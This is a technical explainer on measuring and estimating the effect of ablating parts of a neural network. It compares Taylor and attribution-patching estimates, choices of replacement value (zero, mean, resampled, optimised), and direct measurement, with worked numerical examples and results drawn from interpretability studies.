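# Estimating what an ablation does to a neural network: path integrals, direct measurement and random masks in place of Taylor expansions

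## What an ablation effect is and why Taylor estimates can miss it

Ablation tests what a part of a trained neural network contributes. A researcher removes the part, runs the network again on the same data and records how much worse its predictions become. Engineers who prune networks, deleting parts to make them smaller and faster, look for the parts whose removal worsens predictions least. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, look for the parts that its predictions depend on most.

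A network turns an input into a prediction by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, its input activations, by matrices of learned weights, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, averaged over a set of examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

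A *component* is whatever part the researcher chooses to remove: a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, or one of several matrices that sum to a weight matrix. Give each component a *mask*, a number m that multiplies it, so that m = 1 leaves it intact and m = 0 removes it. Masks in between give networks in which the component is merely weaker, and the straight line of networks from m = 1 to m = 0 is the *path*. The *ablation effect* is the loss with the component ablated minus the loss of the intact network, on the same data. (Setting m to 0 puts nothing in the component's place; one can also substitute an average or some other baseline, and the choice changes the answer.)

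A positive effect means that the component was helping. The effect can also be negative, so *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) ranks components by its square.

Measuring every ablation effect directly is difficult because a network has so many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), if each neuron counts separately at each position. Each one needs its own run of the network. The gradient of the loss, which lists the loss's slopes with respect to every weight or activation, takes only one extra run backwards through the layers, so it is an appealing way to predict the ablation effects.

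### The loss as a function of the mask

Write ℓ(m) for the loss when one component has mask m and every other mask stays at 1. Ablation is a step of −1 in m, and Taylor's theorem expands the effect of that step around the intact network:

ℓ(0) − ℓ(1) = −ℓ′(1) + ½ ℓ″(1) − ⅙ ℓ‴(ξ), for some ξ between 0 and 1.

The first-order Taylor estimate keeps only −ℓ′(1), extending the slope at the intact network in a straight line to removal. The second-order estimate adds half the curvature, ½ ℓ″(1), and leaves out the last term, the remainder.

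Both estimates are old. In 1988, Mozer attached gates with value 1 to a network and measured importance by the negative slope of the loss in each gate, which is exactly the first-order estimate. LeCun and co-workers later ranked single weights by curvature, multiplying the second derivative by the squared weight. For a component with weights w, the slope ℓ′(1) equals the sum of gradient times weight over all of them, as Molchanov and colleagues derive with gates of the same kind. The curvature is wᵀHw, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. First-order scores are still used. *DADP* (2026), a pruning method, scores each connection by the first-order term for setting one weight to zero, divided by the size of that weight.

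The step in m is always 1, so the size of the component enters through the derivatives. Its effect is easier to see in terms of activations. If removal shifts a component's activation by a vector δ, the two Taylor terms are g·δ and ½ δᵀHδ, with g and H now taken with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder after these two terms by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how quickly the curvature changes along the path. Doubling the shift multiplies this bound by eight and the leading error of the first-order estimate by four.

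L₃ is a property of the whole path, so nobody can certify a Taylor estimate from the intact network alone. Zhang and Wang had to probe the curvature at three points along the path to estimate L₃, and even then the bound failed for 18% of the component–prompt pairs they tried in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B.

In practice, the estimates often work quite well for small components. Molchanov and colleagues found rank correlations above 93% between their scores and directly measured importance in image classifiers. Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors in language models by comparing the estimates with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. The table gives the mean error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for six of the fourteen combinations of model and task.

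| Model and task | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.41% | 0.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.78% | 8.42% |
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.07% | 12.00% |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.06% | 33.80% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.65% | 65.58% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.34% | 47.48% |

Including curvature reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen cases, though only slightly for factual recall. In the remaining case it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a shift too large for the expansion, because the quadratic that fits the loss near the intact network fits poorly at the far end of the path.

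First-order estimates can also fail when the step is small, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues found that this made one score correlate very poorly with true importance: the square of gradient times weight summed over a large group of weights. For some measures of damage, the slope at the intact network is exactly zero. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predicted probabilities are from those of the intact network. It is zero at the intact network and never negative, so every component gets a first-order estimate of 0. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, replaced between 1% and 3% of each component's output in the language model Pythia-1B and found that the divergence grew almost exactly with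 the square of that fraction (a median fitted power of 2.000 to 2.001).

### Ablating weights and ablating activations

Much of the evidence about Taylor estimates comes from activation patching, while methods that decompose a network's parameters ablate weights. For a single component, the two can be equivalent. A weight matrix can be split into a sum of rank-one pieces u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For input activations a, each piece contributes u(v·a) to the matrix's output, and multiplying the piece by m changes its contribution to m·u(v·a). As long as a stays fixed, a straight path in the weights therefore produces a straight path in that layer's output, and the two kinds of ablation have identical losses and derivatives at every point along it.

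Ji and colleagues rely on a more general identity. Changing one component's parameters in any way gives the same predictions as adding the resulting change in its output to that component's output in the unmodified network. When they tested this in Pythia-1B, adding the change reproduced every scored log-probability exactly for a block of neurons and to within about 0.00002 for an attention head, a gap they attribute to rounding. The identity does not guarantee that the output moves in a straight line as the parameters change. Scaling the weights that determine where a head attends moves the head's output along a curve, because those weights act through a nonlinear function.

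Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that replacing a neuron by a constant is exactly equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights and adding the constant times those weights to the next layer's bias, the fixed vector that the layer adds to its output. No single weight edit can reproduce values borrowed from other inputs, because they differ from example to example. Removing a weight also affects every position in the text, whereas activation patching often alters just one.

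The correspondence breaks down further when several layers change together. If the masks on two successive linear layers are both lowered to t, the second layer receives an input already scaled by t, so its output scales as t². Halfway along a straight path in the weights, only a quarter of the output is left. A patch that moves the second layer's output in a straight line therefore passes through different intermediate networks. Results from activation patching carry over to weights when one component changes, or several pieces of the same matrix, provided the replacement and the positions match, but they are suggestive at best for ablations that span layers.

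### Two redundant components

A small example isolates a failure that no number of derivatives can repair. Let two components have masks m₁ and m₂, and let the loss be

L(m₁, m₂) = max(0, 1 − m₁ − m₂)².

The task requires a combined strength of 1, and either component can supply all of it. At the intact network, (1, 1), the combined strength is 2. Small reductions in strength don't change the loss, so all its derivatives at that point are zero, and every Taylor estimate of any ablation's effect is also zero.

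The Taylor estimate of 0 happens to be correct for a single ablation, because removing either component leaves a combined strength of 1 and so has no effect. Removing both has an effect of size 1, but the Taylor estimate is still 0. Only a method that evaluates the network where m₁ + m₂ is below 1 can detect that the pair matters.

The cubic bound on the remainder does not apply here because it assumes that curvature changes gradually, and in this example the curvature jumps where m₁ + m₂ = 1. Such jumps also occur in networks built on the ReLU function, which outputs zero for every negative input and has a kink at zero. Zhang and Wang defend their smoothness assumption for the smoother functions in most current transformers, but the slope of a smooth function can still change a lot over a short distance.

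Such redundancy occurs in trained networks. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets and measured the difference between its score for the correct closing bracket and its score for a wrong one. After 32,000 training steps, removing all eight attention heads of the first layer together lowered that difference by 2.80, while the drops from removing them one at a time summed to 0.078. Some of the single effects were negative, but even the absolute values summed to only 0.462. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the joint drop was 1.56 and the sum of the single drops was 1.33. The effects of the same eight heads had become nearly additive, so the architecture alone apparently doesn't determine whether single ablations can stand in for a joint one.

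Interactions between components can also appear in the curvature at the intact network, but a score computed one component at a time omits them. Asiaee measured how much of the Hessian lies off its diagonal, in the entries that couple pairs of units, for the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and reported a mean ratio of 0.849.

### Two failures of attribution patching

Attribution patching is a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of activation patching. It multiplies the change in activation between two inputs by the gradient on the original input. Kramár and colleagues documented two ways in which it can assign a low score to a component with a large effect. These underestimates do more harm than overestimates, because a researcher who then directly patches only the top-ranked components will discover the overestimates but never test the components that were scored too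 low.

Taylor estimates can miss an effect when attention is saturated. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn scores into proportions of attention across positions. If only one position's score varies, its proportion follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 8 units above the point where the position would receive half the attention. The proportion is then 0.9997 and the slope about 0.0003. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the proportion falls by 0.50, but the slope predicts a fall of 0.003, and adding the curvature raises the prediction only to 0.013. Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it, which takes less compute than two additional forward runs for all the affected components together. On one factual prompt in Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most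 of the improvement among attention components.

The other kind of miss occurs when positive and negative effects cancel. A component may influence the output directly and also through later layers that partly compensate for it. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true total. To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward run once per layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results. Among neurons, two of the three worst misses that this corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The exact cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem.

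Zhang and Wang argue that such local repairs are incomplete because most of the error arises in the rest of the network. They found that the curvature of the output with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). This is good evidence against correcting a neuron's score by its local curvature. It is weaker evidence against the attention repair, which recomputes a function exactly without using curvature and which they did not include in their comparison. One model can have both a saturated softmax directly after the component and a strongly curved response later in the network.

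### Counting the cost

To compare the compute each method needs, we count one forward pass (a run of the network on a fixed batch of data) as 1 unit and one backward pass, which computes gradients, as about 2. We assume a network with 10,000 components and 20 points on the path for each method that follows one.

Ablating every component separately then takes the compute of 10,001 forward passes, including the intact run. The first-order estimate for all 10,000 masks takes 3, and attribution patching takes 4 because it needs a forward pass on each of two inputs. Computing a separate curvature term for each component takes far more. Zhang and Wang use one forward and two backward passes per component, equivalent to about 5 forward passes, or 50,000 for all of them. Measuring an ablation directly takes one forward pass, so it makes little sense to estimate every single ablation this way.

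There are three families of alternatives to Taylor estimates, and all of them evaluate the network with components partly or fully ablated. Direct measurement computes the loss with single components removed, with random groups removed together, or at points along the path from the intact network to the ablated one. Integrated gradients average the gradient along this path and multiply it by the total change. The path can ablate one component while the others stay fixed, or it can reduce many components together and use the same gradients to score them all. Random masking ablates many components at once by random amounts. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses it in training to split weight matrices into pieces that can be partly or entirely removed on inputs where they do not matter.

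## Choosing what replaces the ablated part: zero, mean, resampled or optimised values

The ablation effect that all of these methods estimate is undefined until someone chooses what replaces the ablated part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs among the choices that interpretability studies often leave implicit. Two methods that use different replacement values estimate different quantities, so a disagreement between them is not evidence that either is inaccurate.

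### Four kinds of replacement

Write A(x) for the component's output on an input x.

*Zero ablation* replaces A(x) with 0 on every input. It measures the effect of removing the component entirely, as an engineer does when pruning a network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation for this reason and treats a large effect only as evidence that removing those heads completely harms the model's performance.

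*Mean ablation* replaces A(x) with its average over a reference set of inputs. The component still makes its typical contribution, so the measured effect comes from losing its variation across inputs.

*Resample ablation* replaces A(x) with the component's value on another input. If the researcher draws that input at random, the component supplies realistic information about the wrong example. The researcher can instead choose a matched counterfactual input, which copies the original except for the detail under study. For a sentence about Mary and John, it might be the same sentence with two other names. The replacement preserves information common to both inputs, so the effect measures the component's part in the model's response to the detail that changed.

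*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which replaces A(x) with the constant that gives the lowest loss. The effect is the increase in loss that remains, even with the best constant, because the component can no longer respond to its input.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the input. This includes zero, mean, optimal and randomly resampled values, but not counterfactual values, which come from a similar input and may still contain useful information about the original.

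### One component, several effects

Suppose a component outputs 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest, and let the loss be the squared change in its output. Zero ablation changes the output by 2 or 4, so the average loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Mean ablation replaces the output with 3, which is always off by 1, so the average loss is 1. A randomly resampled value is correct half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the average loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

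The general rule follows from the component's mean μ and variance σ². For any constant replacement b,

E[(A − b)²] = σ² + (μ − b)².

Setting b = 0 makes the expected squared change E[(A − b)²] equal to the variance plus the squared mean, here 1 + 9 = 10. Setting b = μ leaves only the variance, 1. Replacing A with a random draw A′ gives E[(A − A′)²] = 2σ², because A′ is independent of A and has the same mean and variance.

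When the replacement value comes from a matched input, the mean squared difference between the original and replacement values is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation and both are assumed to have the same mean and the same variance σ². If every input is paired with one from the other half, ρ is −1 and the mean squared difference is 4 when σ² = 1. If the component takes the same value on both members of every pair, ρ is 1 and the mean squared difference is 0, which is correct for a component unaffected by the detail that differs within each pair.

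The mean minimises the formula for constants, so it is the optimal replacement in this example. It is no longer optimal once a nonlinear step follows the component. Suppose the next step computes ReLU(A − 3), and we measure the squared change in its output. Without ablation, the output is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest. Zero, mean and random resampling all give an average squared change of 0.5. The constant 3.5 makes the output 0.5 on every input, which gives an average squared change of 0.25.

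Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can give a lower expected loss than replacing the component with the optimal constant. This is because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

### Carrying out each baseline in the weights

The equivalence that Asiaee proved for neurons also holds for a rank-one piece u vᵀ of a weight matrix. Zero ablation deletes the piece. Mean ablation deletes it and adds the fixed vector u(v·ā) to the layer's bias, where ā is the layer's average input. Optimal ablation adds a trained vector instead. Any constant baseline therefore leaves an ordinary network with a single set of weights. Pruning with a mean baseline adds almost no computation when the network runs, because the corrections for all the pieces in a layer add up to one bias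 vector.

Resampling would add u(v·a′), where a′ comes from another example, so every input needs its own edit. Averaging separately at each position in the text is a milder case, since it needs one bias per position.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages selected weights by zeroing them and, as a check, replaces them with the average weight of the whole matrix, the row or the column. The resulting Kullback–Leibler divergences differed from those under zeroing by a median of 0.008, 0.070 and 0.190 log₁₀ units respectively, or roughly 2%, 17% and 55%. The first difference is small because the whole-matrix average is tiny compared with the weights it replaces. Replacing weights with this average doesn't test mean ablation in the usual sense, because a matrix whose weights average to zero can still have a large average output.

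### Gradients, paths and masks

A Taylor estimate multiplies the gradient by the shift δ, which is now b − A(x), so the estimate depends on the baseline b. If A(x) is 4, the shift is −4 for zero, −1 for a mean of 3 and −2 for a resampled value of 2. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, define their first-order score for weights in the same way, as the gradient times the change the chosen ablation makes to the parameters.

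The same gradient can therefore be used for every baseline, but the estimate is more accurate for some than for others. The leading error of the first-order estimate grows with the square of the shift, and the values of 10, 1 and 2 in the example are the mean squared shifts. With equal curvature, the first-order estimate would have ten times as much error for a zero ablation as for a mean ablation. In an experiment in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based scores that had done well when the replacement came from a counterfactual input did much less well on the same tasks when the replacement was zero. The larger shift is a plausible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

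The baseline is also the end of the path. With a mask m, the component's value becomes

m·A(x) + (1 − m)·b,

and multiplying the component by m is the special case b = 0. A method that averages gradients from 4 down to 0 evaluates different networks from one that stops at 3, and the two will usually produce different scores.

With random masks, the baseline b determines the range of component values at which the network has to keep working. If b is zero and masks lie between 0 and 1, a component whose value is 4 can be set anywhere from 0 to 4, which includes its mean of 3. On an input where its value is 2, it can only be set between 0 and 2. Reaching the mean would take a mask of 1.5, so no permitted mask reproduces mean ablation on that input.

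The shift can even have the wrong sign. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) pairs true statements with false ones and measures each ablation as a signed displacement, where one unit is the difference between the component's values on the two statements in a pair. In our example, one unit is 2. On an input where the component outputs 4, mean ablation moves it half a unit towards its partner's value, and zero ablation moves it two units, well past that value. On an input where it outputs 2, zero ablation moves it one unit away from its partner's value, which exaggerates the signal the researcher meant to remove.

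*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified single-block model. Patching a component changes the model's decision variable in proportion to the contrast between the two inputs, whereas deleting it changes the variable in proportion to the component's own level, and neither quantity bounds the other. For example, patching a component that outputs 100 on every input has no effect, but deleting it may severely harm the model's performance.

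### How far the network strays from its normal activations

Zero is an unusual output for a component unless its outputs are normally near zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this objection to its own main experiments, which use zero ablation, and repeats them with mean ablation.

A component may never output its mean value. Suppose it outputs 2 or 4 equally often, and the next layer computes (A − 3)², where A is the component's output. The result is 1 either way, so resampling correctly shows no effect. Mean ablation replaces A with 3, which lowers the result to 0, a squared change of 1. Zero ablation raises the result to 9, a squared change of 64.

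A resampled value is one that the component takes on some input. Its combination with the values of neighbouring components may still be new to the network, because the replaced component carries information about one input while its neighbours carry information about another. Matched inputs reduce this conflict by keeping most of the text the same. An optimal constant can be any value, including one the component never takes, and only the low loss suggests that the network still works properly with it.

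How much the choice between zeros and means matters in practice depends largely on the squared mean activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena, first with zeros and then with means. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are around 0.0001 or smaller, the performance drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

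When researchers ablate the most important components, the choice of replacement value often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Scores fell by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than either standard deviation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared zeros, means and swapped values in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the first layer's block of neurons ranked as the top component with all three.

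Subtler conclusions are more sensitive to the choice of replacement values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracts circuits, subsets of a model's components that suffice for a task, from different bands of inputs. Under resample ablation, circuits worked slightly better on the band they came from in every model (p ≤ 0.028), which looks like specialisation. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it reversed in two models. The mean-ablation result is weak for models with 410 million parameters or more, because the accuracy of the shared core, against which the study measured the advantage, had fallen to 0.5% or less. Even so, an advantage that holds under only one of three baselines probably comes from the resampled values.

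Zeroing everything outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to low-resource languages, found that the accuracy a selection of heads could sustain varied more under zero ablation. A high score under zero ablation may mean that the chosen heads perform the task, or that zeroing the other heads stopped them from interfering.

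### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson observe that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that later layers need, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value makes the network process the input as if it were a different one, or gives it a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training. Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes must come from spoofing.

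To measure the excess, they used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and each layer's block of neurons in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. No formula gives the optimal constant, so they started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. The second column below gives the effect under the optimal constant as a share of the effect under each replacement, for the median component. The third gives the rank correlation between each replacement's effects and those of counterfactual ablation, which swaps in random names.

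| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, about eight-ninths of a typical zero-ablation effect does not come from lost information. The resampling effect is roughly 1.9 times the mean-ablation effect, close to the factor of two in the simple example, although dividing one median by another is only a rough check.

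The gap widens when many parts are ablated at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the same task and ablated everything else. With optimal constants, the best circuit's loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resampling.

Li and Janson also compared the optimised circuits with one that earlier researchers had found by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's. With the other baselines, even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower. Because the manual circuit is based on a detailed understanding of the model, Li and Janson take the larger gap as a sign that the other baselines penalise that circuit for spoofing.

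That argument has some force, but a fitted constant can still carry a lot of information about the task, for example that the next word is always a name, even though it carries none about the individual prompt. When a circuit search trains constants for hundreds of excluded components, those constants may contribute some of the performance credited to the circuit. The effect measured with optimised constants is best read as a lower bound on how much removal reduces performance. It is weaker evidence that the remaining parts perform the task unaided.

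Li and Janson get sharper results in a second application, locating where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They erase the subject of a sentence, restore one group of layers and record how much of the correct answer's probability returns. When they erased the subject with the usual random noise, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2%, and restoring layers that seem unimportant still recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimised constant instead of noise, these figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

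Optimised values require a training run for each component, or one joint run for a circuit. For the 10,000 components in our running comparison, 100 steps of gradient descent each, at about 3 forward passes per step, would take the equivalent of 3 million forward passes. Computing the means for all of them takes one pass over the reference data.

### The benchmark's comparison of baselines

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared three of these baselines within edge attribution patching, a scoring method that applies attribution patching to the connections between components. A circuit keeps the highest-scoring connections, and the benchmark measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when everything else is ablated. It averages the shortfall or overshoot over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Three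 combinations of model and task have results for all three baselines.

| Model and task | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing the right name | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, choosing the right name | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual values also beat means in all eight remaining combinations. Part of this advantage comes from the test. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual ablations, including those found with other baselines, and they acknowledge that this helps the circuits that were found with counterfactual ablations too.

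The benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, which allows a check that avoids the problem. The score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. This is only one small model, but the order is the reverse of what the other results suggest.

The benchmark is also a limited test of optimal ablation. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues trained theirs beforehand to save compute, then used them in the first-order estimate.

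They prefer counterfactual inputs because each component then takes only values it would really produce. They add that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it swaps in a random name, they find the circuit for preferring the correct name to a random one, which is only part of producing the correct name. A score from matched inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers built the pairs.

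### Do methods that ablate parameters avoid the choice?

Stochastic parameter decomposition and its successors scale down pieces of weight matrices, without specifying a replacement activation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a 67-million-parameter language model this way in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They contrast this with activation patching, where the researcher has to pick zero, a mean or another value, and write that working on parameters "avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space".

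The method has a built-in zero baseline, because a mask of 0 sets a piece's contribution to 0. This is exactly zero ablation, and in the example the damage would be 10. The claim is literally true only in that nobody has to supply an activation.

There are good reasons to use zero as the baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues want to know which parameters the network uses on a given input, and a parameter that supplies the same constant every time is certainly in use. Mean ablation would hide this, because replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing. They also point out that the pieces sum to the original matrices, so any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. Methods that replace layers with wider, differently built ones lack this property.

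Zero is also a natural value for pieces that are rarely active. If a piece contributes 10 on 1% of inputs and nothing otherwise, its mean is 0.1, and the squared mean adds only 0.01 to a variance of 0.99, so zero and mean ablation agree to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues train their pieces to matter rarely, and the model needs only about 205 of nearly 10,000 at each position in a text. But a piece that doesn't matter can still be active. They note that a piece can respond strongly to the activations at its own layer and have its effect suppressed later, and the squared mean of such a piece may be large.

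A valid set of weights also doesn't guarantee normal activations. Shah and colleagues, who also ablate by setting parameters to zero, warn that this systematically shifts activations away from those the network usually produces, rather than truly removing the component. Their scores predict the effect of that shift.

A learned decomposition, unlike a fixed component, can separate the constant part of the output from the varying part. Suppose the layer's input is (1, s), where s is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the weights are (3, 1), so that the output 3 + s is again 2 or 4. Deleting both weights gives a mean squared error of 10. If the decomposition splits them into (3, 0) and (0, 1), deleting only the first piece gives an error of 9, and deleting only the second gives an error of 1. Zeroing the second piece is the same as mean ablation of the original component. Training could find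 this split only if the input contains something constant for the first piece to multiply, and the first piece would then count as important on every input.

The original version of the method, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), leaves biases whole and treats them as a component that is active on every input. Setting all of a layer's weight pieces to zero therefore leaves its output equal to its bias c, and the mean squared error is σ² + (μ − c)², where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of the layer's total output. In the earlier example, where the output is 2 or 4, the error is 10 if the bias is 0, 1 if the bias is 3 (so the weights contribute −1 or 1), and 5 if the bias is 5 (so the weights contribute −3 or −1).

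The undecomposed bias is therefore the baseline for the layer as a whole. Training set it to suit the intact network, not to serve as a baseline, and two networks with identical outputs can split the same computation differently between weights and biases. As a remedy, Bushnaq and colleagues mention treating the bias as an extra column of the weight matrix whose input is always 1, but they leave this for future work. That column would provide the constant input that the (1, s) example relies on, and each piece could then learn an offset that centres its contribution on zero.

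The decomposition has to do more than survive one zero ablation, because the output should stay stable for every mask between the causal importance and 1. Still, the masks can only shrink a contribution. A component that contributes zero on an input therefore passes under every mask, even though patching in its value from an input where it is active might change the prediction completely.

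## Measuring the loss directly: single ablations, points along the path and random groups

Once a researcher has fixed the data and the baseline, they can measure a component's ablation effect without approximation by running the network twice. Faster methods are judged against this measurement, so its errors and the compute it requires matter even to someone who will never apply it to a whole network.

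### A full ablation as a finite difference

Measuring the effect of an ablation directly takes two runs on the same batch of data, with the loss recorded on every token. The first run uses the intact network. The second sets the component's mask to 0, which replaces the component with the baseline, and leaves every other mask at 1. The effect is the ablated loss minus the intact loss on each token, averaged over the tokens.

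This is a finite difference, the usual way to probe a function without its derivatives. For a step of size h in the mask,

D(h) = [ℓ(1 − h) − ℓ(1)] / h.

As h shrinks, D(h) approaches −ℓ′(1), the first-order Taylor estimate. A small step is therefore inefficient, because it takes one forward pass per component to approximate slopes that a single backward pass computes for all of them. At h = 1, D(h) equals ℓ(0) − ℓ(1), the ablation effect itself. This result is exact whatever the loss does between the two masks, but only for that component, data and baseline. The full step also works for measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the first-order estimate is zero because the slope at the intact network is zero.

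In the running comparison, measuring the loss at 20 points on each component's path takes 200,000 forward passes, compared with 10,000 for the endpoints alone. Ablating a component leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so a program can store their activations and start each pass from the component's own layer. If the components are spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the compute but uses more memory.

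### Rounding and sampling error

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 2 and 4, a common range for a language model's loss, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0156 apart. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.004. If the loss goes from 3.102 to 3.106, both values round to 3.109 and the recorded effect is zero. If it goes from 3.100 to 3.104, they round to 3.094 and 3.109, and the recorded effect is about four times the true one. In 32-bit arithmetic the spacing in this range is about 0.0000002, so the loss should at least be computed and averaged in that format. Rounding inside the network remains if the activations are in bfloat16.

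Small steps make the problem worse, because dividing by h also divides the rounding error by h. With h = 0.01, a rounding error of 0.0156 becomes an error of 1.56 in the slope. The step has to be small enough to limit the error from curvature but large enough to limit the error from rounding. Measuring a full ablation avoids this compromise, because the quantity of interest is the change in loss over the whole step.

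The other source of error is the finite sample of text. Some tokens are much harder to predict than others, and running both networks on the same tokens cancels most of that variation. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 3 across tokens, and the ablation changes individual losses by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10,000 tokens, the standard errors are:

- separate samples for the two networks: √(3² + 3²)/100 ≈ 0.042
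- the same tokens for both: 0.2/100 = 0.002

A true effect of 0.01 is five standard errors on shared tokens and invisible on separate ones. Separate samples would need 450 times as many tokens, or 4.5 million per network, to match the precision. (Real tokens from the same document are not independent, so it is safer to compute the standard error from differences between whole documents.)

### What a loss curve shows that its endpoint does not

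The full ablation measures the loss only at the last point of the path. In the example with two redundant components, lowering both masks together to m gives a loss of max(0, 1 − 2m)².

| Both masks | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |

The curve is flat until the masks reach one half, then rises increasingly steeply. The endpoint gives the joint effect, 1, and the rest of the curve shows that the network can lose half of each component without harm. But when only the first mask is lowered, the loss stays at 0 even when the component is fully removed. Measuring twenty points on each component's own path would therefore take 200,000 passes and still miss the pair's joint effect.

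A curve can also dip before it rises. Suppose a component adds 4m to a value that should be 3 on some input, so that the loss is (4m − 3)². The loss is 1 in the intact network (m = 1), falls to 0 at m = 0.75, and rises to 9 when the component is removed (m = 0). Extrapolating from the slope at the intact network gives an effect of −8, but the true effect is +8. The component helps, but its output is a third too large on this input. Training pushes the average slope towards zero, so such dips should be easier to find on single prompts or narrow tasks than on the training data as a whole.

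Plateaus and thresholds occur in language models, at least when the disturbance is large. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. The response stayed small for small angles and then climbed. They defined the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest angle at which the median response over 30 short prompts crossed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

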